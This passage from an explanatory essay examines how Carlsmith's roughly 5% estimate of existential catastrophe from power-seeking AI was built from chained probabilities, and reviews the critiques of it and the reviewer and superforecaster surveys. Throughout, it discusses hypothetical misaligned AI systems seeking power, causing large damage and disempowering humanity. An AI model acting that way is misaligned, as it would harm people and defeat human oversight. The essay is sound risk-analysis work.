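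For AI, Carlsmith's main candidates were a fast or concentrated "take-off", meaning a sudden rise in AI capabilities or one confined to a few actors, a general incompetence of civilisation, and the possibility that "Eliezer is right about stuff in general". The last concerns whose judgement to trust. Carlsmith saw little connection in the world itself between how hard alignment is, how soon powerful AI arrives and how well society responds. But one group of people is pessimistic about all three, so learning that they were right about one is a reason to trust them more on the others.

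He followed this thought to a chain with two steps. The first is AGI by 2070. The second takes the view of Yudkowsky and others at MIRI that doom is more than X% likely if AGI arrives by then, and asks how probable it is that they are right. Carlsmith put no numbers on this version. Soares's own answers to the last two of the three steps, 95% and 95%, imply an X of about 90. With Carlsmith's 65% standing in for the first step, even a 10% chance that the pessimists are right gives

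65% × 10% × 90% = 5.9%

This is already more than 5.1%, before adding any risk in the worlds where the pessimists are wrong. Anyone who accepts both the 65% and a total of 5.1% must therefore give the pessimists less than a 9% chance of being right. That opinion is defensible, but few readers of the six steps would notice they had adopted it. The two-step version also has a weakness, because everything in dispute now depends on one judgement about a group of people. A forecaster who asked how likely the optimists are to be right could anchor on a very different number.

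### Which error matters most

Yudkowsky put the failure to condition on earlier steps "first and foremost" among the errors he listed. In *Multiple stages of fallacy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, AronT (2023) argues that people put too much blame on optional steps and too little on neglected connections between steps. AronT accepts that a full calculation would have to add up every combination of steps that could still lead to the outcome, but says that in most such arguments the outcome more or less implies the steps. AronT thinks it is reasonable to give only a small probability to an AI takeover without Carlsmith's steps, except when control slips away through large networks of individually well-behaved systems. Carlsmith similarly told Soares he doubted that futures in which one of the steps fails account for anything close to half of the risk.

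AronT thinks forecasters get the conditional probabilities wrong in two ways. The first is that one rule of thumb can influence several answers. Somebody who expects sudden jumps in technology will find it more plausible both that alignment is hard and that a misaligned system could take over quickly. When such a person, or someone who expects gradual progress, imagines an early step coming true, they change their mind about that step but not about the rule of thumb.

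AronT considers the second error more important. People usually estimate these probabilities because somebody else disagrees with them, so each step that comes true against their expectations is evidence for the other person's worldview. They should move towards that worldview even if they can't see why it works. AronT compares this to a trader who has lost money on Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday. Although the reasoning behind each trade was unrelated, the trader should hesitate to bet against the market on Boeing on Thursday.

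The probabilities that Carlsmith and Soares gave for the same six steps show how large this effect can be. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that Carlsmith's are right and a 10% chance that Soares's are.

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares | Weighted average | Correct, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems possible and affordable | 65% | 85% | 67% | 67% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 100% | 82% | 82.5% |
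| Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 90% | 45% | 47.7% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 68% | 73.7% |
| Nearly everyone disempowered | 40% | 95% | 45.5% | 60.6% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 95.5% | 97.9% |
| Product | 5.1% | 69.0% | 7.3% | 11.5% |

Averaging the two people's answers step by step gives 7.3%, but the correct answer is 11.5%. Most of the difference comes from the fifth step. That step assumes that the first four have happened, and because Soares considered those much more likely than Carlsmith did, the chance that Soares is right has risen from 10% to 37%. The correct answer for the fifth step is still only 60.6%, so a reluctance to go near 100% explains little of the error here. The calculation would count the pessimists' view twice if Carlsmith's numbers already allowed for it, and he did say that he had tried to allow somewhat for general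 doubts about his own view.

AronT's evidence for the ranking is thin. Reviewers of Carlsmith's report who gave a high probability to one step tended to give high probabilities to others, but AronT warns readers to put almost no trust in the statistical test. The pattern also shows only that people's answers are correlated, since a pessimist and an optimist could each be conditioning perfectly well. AronT adds a mathematical result that idealised reasoners become almost certain of the next statement from a simple source after enough of its statements have proved correct. But this result is about the limit of a long sequence, and Carlsmith's list has six steps. AronT is 75% confident that multiplying usually gives low answers, and admits that nobody seems to have collected good evidence for this.

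### What merging hides

If long lists of steps tempt people to underestimate, a shorter list may help. Soares thought Carlsmith's three steps were somewhat better than six for this reason, since someone who habitually answers about 50% at each step would reach 12.5% rather than about 1.5%. But a shorter list only changes the default answer, and that is no reason to think 12.5% is correct. Carlsmith thought three steps were about the minimum: AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem, and humanity has to fail to solve it. A reasonable person can be unsure of each for different reasons.

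Merging also makes it easier to overlook a requirement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a disaster in five links: a dangerous use of AI, its spread, the failure of attempts to stop it, a civilisation-wide catastrophe and the failure of any recovery. The paper gives no probabilities. Sienicki and Sienicki insist on a separate argument for each link, because evidence that AI could do serious harm is not evidence that nobody would recover from it. They also note that the same institutions may be responsible for both prevention and recovery, which is a reason to judge those two links together. A forecaster can list the links separately and still consider, when estimating the chance that recovery fails, what the failure of prevention has shown about the institutions.

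The number of steps also affects how a forecaster responds to news. Two people might both give 20% to the last of Carlsmith's three steps. One thinks there is an 80% chance that AI systems cause a trillion dollars of damage and a 25% chance that the problem then grows into a catastrophe. The other puts these chances at 25% and 80%. If the damage happens, the first person's estimate should rise to 25% and the second person's to 80%. Someone who had seen only the merged figure could not have predicted this disagreement.

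## Carlsmith's cross-check of his 5% estimate and the objections to it

Carlsmith ran two of these checks on his own estimate. He regrouped his six steps into three, restated both lists in terms of humanity avoiding catastrophe, and published the results in an appendix to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Other researchers criticised both the estimate and the checks, and Carlsmith answered many of them in writing.

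### What Carlsmith claimed for the appendix

A mirror-image version always matches its original, so the four versions contain only two separate estimates, 5.14% and 4.55%. Carlsmith wrote the shorter list mainly to counter the effect of the number of steps, and the positive lists to counter the effect of wording.

Carlsmith doubted that the exercise did much against bias, partly because he had grown used to thinking in terms of the six steps, though a footnote calls the cross-checking "at least somewhat helpful". He also wrote that he had tried to make his probabilities consistent across all the versions. That is sensible for someone who wants coherent beliefs, but it makes the agreement weak evidence, because readers cannot tell how far apart the two estimates were before he adjusted them, or which one he moved. Soares's estimates of 77% from three steps and 69% from six are more informative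 here, because he published both as he first wrote them down.

The appendix also doesn't test a version with many more steps, which Carlsmith thought might be valuable and which would be the most likely to show whether his estimate depends on the number of steps. His six answers have a geometric mean of 61%, meaning that six steps at 61% each would give the same product. If he had split every step in two, the geometric mean would have had to rise to 78% to keep the total at 5.1%. A forecaster who kept answering 61% would have reached 0.26%. Comparing his answers to the twelve steps with his original six would have shown whether his probabilities rise as the steps get smaller.

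### How much noise there is in the 5%

The top of Carlsmith's range, 40%, is 400 times the bottom, 0.1%, but much smaller differences in the individual answers can produce that gap. Six answers of 32% multiply to about 0.1%, and six of 86% multiply to about 40%.

He also built a rough model that drew each answer at random from its range. The results were somewhat less spread out, as expected, since a high draw for one step often comes with a low draw for another. But he noted that this approach misses some of the correlations between steps. Someone who misjudges how competently society handles AI will probably err in the same direction on several steps.

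His best guess also drifted between about 1% and 10%, a much wider range than the gap of 0.59 percentage points between his two versions. Suppose his estimates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and fall between 1% and 10% on nine days out of ten. Two estimates from different days would then differ by more than a factor of two about half the time, and would agree as closely as his published pair only about one time in ten. He could have got closer agreement by making both estimates in one sitting, or by adjusting one to match the other, but agreement reached in either way would not be evidence that 5% is right.

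On the same assumption, if the longer list were halving his result, he would need about eight fresh estimates from each list to distinguish the effect from noise. Few people could make sixteen estimates of the same risk without remembering the earlier ones. But somebody who always answers 50% would get a result eight times as high from three steps as from six, and a difference that large would usually show up in a single pair of estimates.

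The noise also matters for the estimate. Carlsmith remarked that one might find variation towards higher risk especially worrying, and averaging shows why. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance that 5.1% is the right figure, a 10% chance that it is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 40%, the average is 8.1%. The high figure moves the average more because it is about 35 percentage points above 5.1%, while the low one is only five points below. These weights are invented, and Carlsmith did not say how likely he thought either end of his range was. But anyone who thinks the top of the range has a serious chance of being right should not simply report the middle.

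### Soares's 77%

Soares thought 5% was much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* he gave his own answers to the three-step version.

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares | Carlsmith's total if he took only this answer from Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous systems possible and affordable | 65% | 85% | 6.0% |
| Safe systems much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 35% | 95% | 12.4% |
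| Deployed systems cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% | 21.6% |
| Result | 4.55% | 77% | |

The disagreement about when such systems will arrive explains little of the gap between the two results. Soares argued that AI had plausibly come further since 1970 than it still had to go, and that sceptics could no longer name specific obstacles as they had 15 years earlier. Carlsmith replied that some problems, such as emulating human brains, stay very hard despite impressive progress. But if he had accepted Soares's 85% estimate on this point, his total would have been only 6%.

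The difficulty of building safe systems matters more. Soares thought the problem could be too hard to solve in the time between the first sufficiently capable system and the first careless deployment, even if it was not exceptionally hard. He expected that period to be short and chaotic. Carlsmith expected researchers to spend years working with systems advanced enough for them to learn about the real problem. He also gave some weight to the possibility that AI systems mostly do what their training rewards.

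Soares and Carlsmith differ most on what happens after dangerous systems are in use. Soares doubted that an AI system would often do a trillion dollars of damage without being able to kill everyone, so he expected few useful warnings. He also thought society would waste any it got, and pointed to COVID-19 as a ten-trillion-dollar warning that had not led governments to stop research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found that example fairly compelling, but countered with the strong reactions to much smaller nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. He thought an AI disaster that killed 50 million people would lead to research bans and intense international coordination.

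Carlsmith told Soares that he had been thinking about revising the fifth of his six steps, in which a trillion-dollar disaster grows into the disempowerment of nearly everyone, because the two events might be more correlated than he had assumed. His published answers imply the following split, given that the first three steps have come true.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Less than a trillion dollars of damage | 35% |
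| A trillion dollars of damage, but no disempowerment | 39% |
| A trillion dollars of damage, then disempowerment | 26% |

If Soares is right that there is little room between the two disasters, the 39% should shrink, but that does not determine where the probability should go. Moving all of it to the first row would leave Carlsmith's total at 5.1%, while moving all of it to the last row would raise the total to 12.8%. So a forecaster who accepts that the two steps are closely connected still has to decide whether the connection makes catastrophe more likely.

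Some of the gap between 5% and 77% may come from different definitions. Soares said he used his own idea of which AI systems are worth worrying about, which was broader than Carlsmith's in some ways and scarier in others. But he thought the gap was too large for method to explain and called it a "significant object-level disagreement", meaning one about AI itself.

### Did the format decide the answer?

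Soares also worried that the report's probabilities were mostly a product of the multiple-stage fallacy. He observed that 5% is strikingly close to the geometric mean of two estimates, one from assigning middling probabilities to six steps and the other from assigning them to three.

Carlsmith's numbers do not follow that pattern. Someone who gives similar answers to every question should get a much higher result from the short list, but Carlsmith's short list came out slightly lower. His typical answer fell from 61% with six steps to 36% with three. An underlying belief of about 5%, adjusted to each format, would explain this better than a habit of saying 50%. But the same numbers would also result if he had got his 5% from the six steps and then chosen three answers to match. He reconciled the versions before publishing them, so the appendix cannot rule this out.

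Soares's numbers are evidence against a strong version of the charge. He multiplied probabilities for the same steps as Carlsmith and got a much higher answer, so the format does not force a low one. Going from three steps to six lowered his estimate by a factor of 1.1, whereas his three-step answer was 17 times Carlsmith's. However, he was on guard against the fallacy, and people who have never heard of it may be more affected.

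His other objection was that the result depends on which outcome a forecaster writes as a chain. Carlsmith could fairly reply that the positive versions were not meant to address that problem, but the objection still identifies a real gap, because his appendix contains no survival chain and nothing else in it tests whether writing catastrophe as the chain made his answer too low. Carlsmith said he found Soares's framing helpful and wanted to work out a version he could endorse.

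He did not want to treat every argument the same way, however. He thought a good list divides an argument where it naturally divides, and that finding those places takes "discriminating taste". He gave the example of a chief executive who describes a very specific plan for a company. The plan has many parts, but they are connected because the executive can also push the plan through. Multiplying separate guesses about each part would miss this connection.

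This is a good reason not to count steps mechanically. But a forecaster's taste is hard for others to check, and it is a weak defence against the objection that he chose the wrong list. According to a summary of Soares's reply, he thought writing survival as a list of alternatives would push its probability far too high unless the forecaster was very good at giving extreme conditional probabilities, and he saw no evidence that Carlsmith was.

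Carlsmith's better answer to the suggestion that he had padded the argument was that three steps are close to the minimum. Soares had used the three-step list to state his own disagreement, so he could hardly object to its length. But this reply doesn't show whether 35% and 20% were the right answers to the last two questions.

### Lifland's safe state

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed the report for Open Philanthropy, made a similar complaint and proposed a different remedy. He suggested that, just as players of a strategy board game think about reaching positions from which they will probably win, a forecaster could ask how likely humanity is to reach a state in which existential catastrophe is extremely unlikely. It might be enough at first to reach an intermediate position. His example combined a slowdown by the main AI developers, safe AI systems that police dangerous ones, and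 a great deal of further alignment research.

Lifland gave two reasons why asking about catastrophe leads to low answers. People imagine one AI system or one group of systems going wrong, and lose sight of how many developers there might be. They also dislike very high probabilities, even where the number of developers might justify one. If 20 developers each have an independent 5% chance of releasing a system that disempowers humanity, the chance that at least one does is 64%. Carlsmith's fourth step covers every developer because it says "some deployed systems", but Lifland argued that people tend not to answer it that way.

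Carlsmith replied that the chance of a nearly ideal future is too broad a question because it covers misuse of safe AI, other threats to humanity's existence, and futures that are merely mediocre. He agreed that a state in which nobody deploys AI systems that disempower humanity is important, and that he could have emphasized it more. Lifland answered that one can ask which states are stable enough to prevent catastrophe without asking whether they are ideal.

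The reply therefore works against the most ambitious version of the proposal but not the narrower one. The narrower question is useful because Carlsmith's steps don't cover it. His estimate stops at 2070, and humanity could reach that year without being safe. He gave a 35% chance that dangerous systems will not be possible and affordable by then. In the other 65% of futures, humanity either reaches a stable state or remains exposed. If a stable state rules out catastrophe, all of his 5.1% must fall in the futures where humanity remains exposed.

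| Chance of a stable state by 2070 | Chance that dangerous systems are feasible and there is no stable state | Risk of catastrophe by 2070 in those futures |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 9.3% |
| 30% | 35% | 14.7% |
| 50% | 15% | 34.2% |

Somebody who accepts 5.1% but doubts that humanity will reach a stable state must believe that humanity will probably avoid catastrophe without reaching one. With a 10% chance of stability, humanity has to avoid catastrophe in about 91% of the futures where it remains exposed. This is easier to believe if dangerous systems arrive in 2065 than if they arrive in 2030. This belief also implies little about safety after 2070, and Carlsmith noted that his estimates would be higher for later dates.

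Lifland's own answers to the original six steps multiply to 30%, so he disagreed with Carlsmith before changing the question. He expected his proposal to raise other reviewers' estimates, and it might have, but he gave no estimate of the chance of reaching a safe state to compare with his 30%.

### Objections to the draft

Rob Bensinger of MIRI also criticized the estimate in the discussion under Carlsmith's Effective Altruism Forum post, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021). He restated the 5% chance of catastrophe as a 95% chance of no catastrophe, which seemed to him "an awful lot of confidence". He thought the world looked like one headed for catastrophe unless something surprising happened. He argued that if a claim is true, a careful study should not end about 94% confident that it is false unless the method has gone wrong.

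That principle is too strong. A well-calibrated forecaster who gives 5% to a hundred claims should expect about five of them to be true, without having made any mistake about those five. Carlsmith gave the example of Bob, who has been wrong in 99 predictions out of 100. It is right to doubt Bob's next prediction, even if it turns out to be correct. Bensinger had already granted that a claim made up of enough unlikely parts can deserve 5% after months of study, so his objection depends on whether an AI catastrophe is that kind of claim.

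Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, denied that 5% and 95% are equally bold estimates here, because most events as specific as "humans build an AI that permanently disempowers them" never happen. People take this one seriously only because of an argument for it, so a forecaster has to judge how likely the argument is to be right. But Christiano accepted part of the criticism of chain estimates. When people are competently trying to bring something about, the success of each step depends on how hard they are trying, and a forecaster who misses this will always estimate too low a probability. He applied this point to building powerful AI, which he thought people had strong incentives to do. He also thought that the typical view at MIRI was overconfident.

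Bensinger asked what the world would look like if the claim were true. Carlsmith said he would raise his estimate if experts as established as climate scientists, with models of similar quality, agreed on a much higher figure, or if people with a record of predicting such catastrophes decades ahead gave one. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, suggested that if humans were too bad at coordinating to prevent an AI disaster, there would have been a nuclear war since the Second World War and aeroplanes would crash far more often. Air safety is a doubtful comparison because airlines learned from many crashes that the rest of the world survived. It is reassuring about AI only if AI failures also begin small, which Soares denied.

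Bensinger also suspected that people who worry about AI lower their published figures to avoid sounding like cranks. Carlsmith replied that people can also go too high out of caution, and that he was trying to do neither. He mentions in the report that most of the people he discussed these questions with were already concerned about AI, which could have pushed his estimate up. The appendix cannot detect either pressure, because a bias that moves every answer the same way would leave the six-step and three-step versions in agreement.

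Carlsmith's allowance of one or two percentage points for routes outside his six steps is also less well supported than it looks. In the discussion he said only that he did not think the other routes he had in mind made up more than about half of the risk. If they made up exactly half, the total would be 10.3%. One commenter described a route in which building safe systems is easy, but a reckless teenager builds a dangerous one in a basement anyway. Carlsmith's third step is false in that case, so his six-step estimate does not include it.

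Wei Dai, a computer engineer, pointed out that an estimate depends on how the forecaster defines the category. A narrow definition of misaligned AI moves some disasters into a broader class of AI risks, and the smaller estimate that results may falsely reassure readers. Dai wanted anyone who estimates one such risk to also estimate the total risk from AI and the total existential risk. Regrouping the six steps would not reveal this problem, because every version in the appendix estimates the probability of the same outcome.

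Ben Pace, who helps run the forum LessWrong, doubted the whole approach. In Pace's view, the philosopher Nick Bostrom examines one simple argument from every side and so finds considerations that overturn it. Pace suspected that assigning probabilities to six claims removes the tools that keep such reasoning sound. Carlsmith replied that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is also easy to read as an argument in several steps, but Bostrom gave them no probabilities, so it is unclear how likely he thought the conclusion was. Gregory Lewis, another commenter, wrote that good forecasters often break questions down this way because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events, though the longest chain he could remember using had four steps.

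Carlsmith doubted that many critics would accept his probability for each step and reject only the multiplication. He expected them to dispute the steps, as Soares and Lifland had done so far. Haydn Belfield, who studied existential risk at Cambridge, also said that the report did not argue enough for the fifth step, and Carlsmith broadly agreed. But this pattern does not show that anyone judged the steps before the conclusion. People can choose six high or low probabilities to fit how likely they already think catastrophe is.

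## Surveys that asked for both the steps and the overall probability

Few of Carlsmith's critics gave an overall probability separate from their answers to the steps, so their disagreements with him rarely show whether multiplying the step probabilities distorts an estimate. Two groups gave both kinds of answer. Open Philanthropy sent a draft of his report to outside reviewers, and the forecasting company Good Judgment later asked its own forecasters nearly the same questions.

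### What the comparison can show

Suppose someone accepts Carlsmith's probabilities for the six steps, which multiply to 5.1%, but also gives a 15% chance that all six happen. As with merged and split steps, the conflict doesn't show which answer is wrong.

The size of the gap between the product and the direct estimate limits how it can be closed. Raising a step with probability p to 100% multiplies the product by 1/p, and no change to that step can raise the product further. Carlsmith's two lowest steps were each 40%, and raising either one to 100% would bring his total to only 12.8%. Someone who starts from his answers but believes the total is 15% must therefore change at least two of them. If the direct estimate is smaller than the product, lowering any one step far enough will match it.

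To decide which number to trust, readers need to know something about how the forecaster arrived at each. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, wrote in his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* that he found it hard to separate the step about a trillion dollars of damage from the step about disempowerment. He wanted to skip the damage step and estimate disempowerment directly. A trillion dollars of damage could mean a financial crash, a pandemic that starts in a lab or the collapse of a valuable company, and he thought these implied very different levels of danger. Carlsmith agreed that the step was ambiguous, and added that AI systems might outgrow human institutions without damaging anything.

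When a step is this vague, a forecaster has little to condition on, so a direct estimate of the overall probability is probably better. When the steps are clear but numerous, multiplying their probabilities is probably better, because someone who judges the outcome as a whole can forget one of the requirements.

The comparison is also uninformative if the forecaster calculated the overall probability by multiplying the step probabilities, or if the two figures describe different events. A forecaster who includes routes to catastrophe outside the six steps should give an overall probability above the product, and that difference is not a sign of bias.

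### The first reviewers

Open Philanthropy asked its reviewers for a probability for each step as they went through the report. At the end, it listed Carlsmith's six answers and his total of about 5%, then asked for the reviewer's "own rough overall probability" of catastrophe from scenarios where all six steps are true. That order encourages reviewers to multiply their step probabilities. Garfinkel replied that his answers implied 0.4%.

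Twelve reviewers, mostly philosophers and AI researchers, let Open Philanthropy publish their reviews. The middle column below multiplies the answers each of them gave.

| Reviewer | Product of the reviewer's answers | Overall probability the reviewer gave |
|---|---|---|
| Soares (three steps) | 77% | More than 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 65% |
| Lifland | 30% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 11.4% | 12% |
| Nanda | 9.0% | 9% |
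| Tarsney | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 2.3% | 2% |
| Wallace (no answer to the last step) | 1.7% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 0.52% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 0.41% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | Not calculable | Less than 0.001% |

Nine of the twelve reviewers gave an overall probability equal or very close to the product of their steps. In a typical case, Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, gave steps that multiply to 0.52% and a total of 0.5%. Most or all of the totals probably came from multiplying, so these matches are not evidence that the reviewers' direct judgements supported their steps.

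Lifland certainly multiplied, because he wrote out the calculation, 65% × 90% × 75% × 90% × 80% × 95% ≈ 30%. He also gave 35% to 40% for any existential catastrophe that AI brings about, including those outside the six steps, such as when people deploy systems that do not even look attractive. Because that is a different event, the extra five to ten points do not test the 30% either. His allowance for other routes is proportionally similar to Carlsmith's. It adds between a sixth and a third to his product, while Carlsmith's one or two percentage points add between a fifth and two-fifths.

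Soares wrote "more than 77%" for the same reason. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he explained that he assigned some additional probability to catastrophes that do not quite fit his three steps.

That leaves Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who expected powerful AI by about 2030. His steps multiply to 44%, but he put the overall probability at 65%. In a comment on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he said his real view was somewhat more pessimistic than the product of his steps, for reasons related to the multiple-stage fallacy.

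No single step can explain the difference. Raising his lowest answer, 75% for the difficulty of building safe systems, to 100% would bring the product only to 58%. To reach 65%, he would also have to raise his probability that dangerous systems become possible and affordable from 77% to 86%. If he kept the 77%, the other five steps would have to average about 97%, up from about 89%, so his 65% would commit him to near certainty about everything that follows the arrival of such systems. He may well hold that view, since he thought disempowerment very likely once serious failures occur. But his 65% may also include some probability for routes outside the six steps, in which case the real conflict is smaller.

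### The Good Judgment forecasters

Good Judgment sells predictions by "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate forecasts. The FTX Future Fund started the project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took it over after FTX collapsed, under a $231,000 contract. Carlsmith published the results in 2023.

In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten with expertise in AI and eleven without, answered the questions working alone. Good Judgment then posted the questions on a platform where they could challenge each other and revise their answers, and other superforecasters added their own. Good Judgment reopened the questions for a final round in May 2023 and took the median of everyone's latest forecasts.

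The survey closely followed the earlier questionnaire, with one addition. Its final part described the multiple-stage fallacy and asked forecasters whether the product differed significantly from the direct estimate they would have given, and in which direction.

This question is a weak test. It mentions the suspected bias and its direction before asking forecasters whether they have it, which may lead some to report a gap and others to defend their numbers. It also comes after the six steps, so forecasters have to imagine what they would have said if they hadn't multiplied. Finally, it asks only for a direction, not a second number.

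The forecasters' numbers are more useful because all 21 are public, while four people kept their written reviews private. For four of the 21, the steps cannot be compared with the total: one left a step blank, one gave the total only as less than 1%, one gave it as "20% or around 0%", and one gave two sets of answers, which Carlsmith averaged. Of the other 17, 13 gave a total equal to the product of their answers, apart from small differences that look like rounding. Two of those totals were 0.000002% and 0.000009%, which are unlikely to come from intuition, so these people had evidently multiplied.

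Only four forecasters gave a total that clearly differs from their product.

| Forecaster | Product of the six answers | Overall probability | Direction of the direct figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI expert 4 | 0.007% | 5% | Higher |
| AI expert 9 | 0.4% | 15% | Higher |
| Non-expert 1 | 2.8% | 5% | Higher |
| Non-expert 6 | 16% | 12% | Lower |

Three of the four gaps are in the direction that the multiple-stage fallacy predicts, but the two largest probably come from a misreading. In both, the forecaster's total equals their answer to the disempowerment step, 5% for Expert 4 and 15% for Expert 9. Expert 9 gave only a 10% chance that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, even if all the earlier steps happened, so the chance of all six steps cannot be 15%, however closely the steps are connected. Expert 4's 5% has the same problem, since they gave 7% to the trillion dollars of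 damage and 6% to the final step.

The two smaller gaps look more like real differences of judgement, and they point in opposite directions. Both non-experts gave the disempowerment step a probability of 20%. Non-expert 1 would have to raise that to about 36% to match their overall estimate of 5%, and non-expert 6 would have to lower it to 15% to match their overall estimate of 12%. Non-expert 1 had just read Carlsmith's published figure, which is also 5%, and may have been influenced by it.

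About 30 people, including Kokotajlo, estimated both the steps and the overall probability, but perhaps only three gave a direct estimate that was separate from their steps and about the same event. Two of those direct estimates were 1.5 and 1.8 times the product of the steps, and the third was 0.75 times the product. Three comparisons are far too few to estimate the size of the bias or even establish its direction. If Good Judgment had collected the overall figure first and the steps some weeks later, it would have had up to 21 usable comparisons.

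### Why group medians do not multiply

In May 2023, the group's median estimates for the steps multiply to about 0.2%, while the median answer to the overall question was 1%, five times as high. Carlsmith pointed out this difference in a footnote. It looks like the multiple-stage fallacy, but the gap in the first round was in the other direction.

| | Carlsmith | Superforecasters, September 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
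|---|---|---|---|
| Systems possible and affordable | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Nearly everyone disempowered | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the figures above | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Overall probability | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

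In September 2022 the product of the step probabilities was three times the median overall estimate, and by May 2023 it was a fifth of the median overall estimate. If these gaps measured bias, multiplying would have made the forecasters' estimates too high in the first round and too low in the last.

This is because the median of a set of products need not equal the product of the medians. Suppose three forecasters each estimate the probabilities of two steps.

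| Forecaster | Step 1 | Step 2, given step 1 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| B | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 9% |

The medians for the two steps multiply to 1%, but the median forecaster's product is 9%. All three forecasters are consistent if each gives their own product as the overall probability. If forecaster C had answered 90% to both steps, the medians would have multiplied to 81%, while the median product would still have been 9%. So the product of the medians can be higher or lower than the median overall probability even when no forecaster has made a mistake.

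The September 2022 answers show the same effect. Among the eighteen forecasters who gave a single number for the overall probability, the median answer was 0.25%. Multiplying each person's step probabilities gives a median of about 0.2%, so the threefold gap in that round almost disappears when the products are calculated person by person.

Good Judgment published only the medians for May 2023, so nobody outside the project can repeat the calculation. The fivefold gap might come entirely from the way the answers combine, or some forecasters might have judged the overall risk higher than their steps implied. The group answering may also have differed between questions, since new forecasters had joined.

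The medians were especially unstable for the last step, the claim that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. In the first round, eleven forecasters gave it more than 70%, and seven gave it 20% or less. Only two of the 20 answers fell between 50% and 95%. When a group is divided like this, a few people changing their minds or joining can move the median a long way. The median fell from 76.5% to 40% between the rounds, which by itself nearly halves the product. Carlsmith regards this step as largely a question of ethics rather than forecasting.

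The superforecasters' medians help locate their disagreement with Carlsmith. In May 2023, their medians for the first four steps, which end with a trillion dollars of damage, multiplied to about 10%, close to his 13.5%. Almost all of the difference comes from the last two steps, which multiply to 2% for the superforecasters and 38% for Carlsmith.

### The 6% figure for 2200

The superforecasters also answered a question that does not use Carlsmith's steps. They estimated the chance that, if artificial general intelligence exists by 2070, humanity will go extinct or have its potential drastically curtailed by 2200 because it loses control of that technology. Their median estimate in May 2023 was 6%.

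This estimate isn't directly comparable with the 0.2% or the 1% because it assumes that AGI arrives, while those figures include the chance that dangerous systems do not arrive. The forecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070, so the unconditional figure is about 2.4%. The original estimate also allows an extra 130 years for things to go wrong, and doesn't require strong incentives or a trillion dollars of damage.

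The 2.4% is compatible with either of the other estimates. If the chance of catastrophe through the six steps by 2070 is 1%, about 1.4 percentage points remain for later catastrophes and other routes. If it is 0.2%, about 2.2 points remain. The forecasters put the chance of AGI by 2043 at 12%, and by their figures, if AGI arrives by 2070, there is a 70% chance it arrives after 2043. Most of the danger could therefore plausibly come after 2070.

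The definitions of the technology differ too. The group gave an 80% chance that systems of the kind Carlsmith describes will be possible and affordable by 2070, but a 40% chance of AGI by then. Carlsmith noted that both estimates can be right because the thresholds differ, but he was unsure whether the difference justified so large a gap. His systems need only outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, whereas AGI suggests something broader. A forecaster who thought the two technologies were nearly the same would have to change one of the estimates, and replacing the 80% with 40% would halve the product to 0.1%.

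### Surveys since then

Later surveys appear to have added few comparisons of this kind, because their organisers mostly collected overall probabilities. In July 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published the results of its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 88 superforecasters gave a median of 0.38% for human extinction from AI by 2100 and 29 experts gave 3%. The superforecasters' median lies between the 0.2% and the 1% from Good Judgment, but FRI counted only outcomes that leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. That excludes many of the futures Carlsmith worries about, in which people survive but lose power.

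Other people's estimates may also have influenced these direct ones. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%. If participants anchored on that list, their overall figures are a poor check on a chain estimate, because some of the listed figures may themselves have come from chains.

In April and May 2023 FRI also brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about it. The groups' median estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 were 0.12% and 20%, a ratio of more than 160. For the few people who clearly gave separate estimates for Carlsmith's steps and for the whole, the product of the steps differed from the overall estimate by a factor of less than two. Even if multiplying lowers estimates by that much, it would explain very little of the disagreement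 between the two groups.

FRI's more recent panel of AI experts, known as LEAP, shows how an overall question can contain hidden steps. The institute had the experts forecast which description of AI progress the panel would choose in 2030. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be rapid. The expert also thinks that the panel would call it rapid 90% of the time if it were, and 20% of the time if it were not. The chance that the panel will choose "rapid" is then

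0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

Two experts who answer 36% and 23% may agree completely about AI and differ only in how they read the question. Comparing such an answer with a chain estimate would then show a gap of 13 percentage points that is unrelated to how people multiply.

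## Experiments on whether consistency checks improve forecasts

Nobody can score the survey answers about AI catastrophe yet, because the outcome is unknown. Researchers have therefore tested similar checks on questions whose answers they knew or would soon learn. These experiments show how often people's probabilities conflict and whether removing the conflict makes the probabilities more accurate.

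### An event and its opposite

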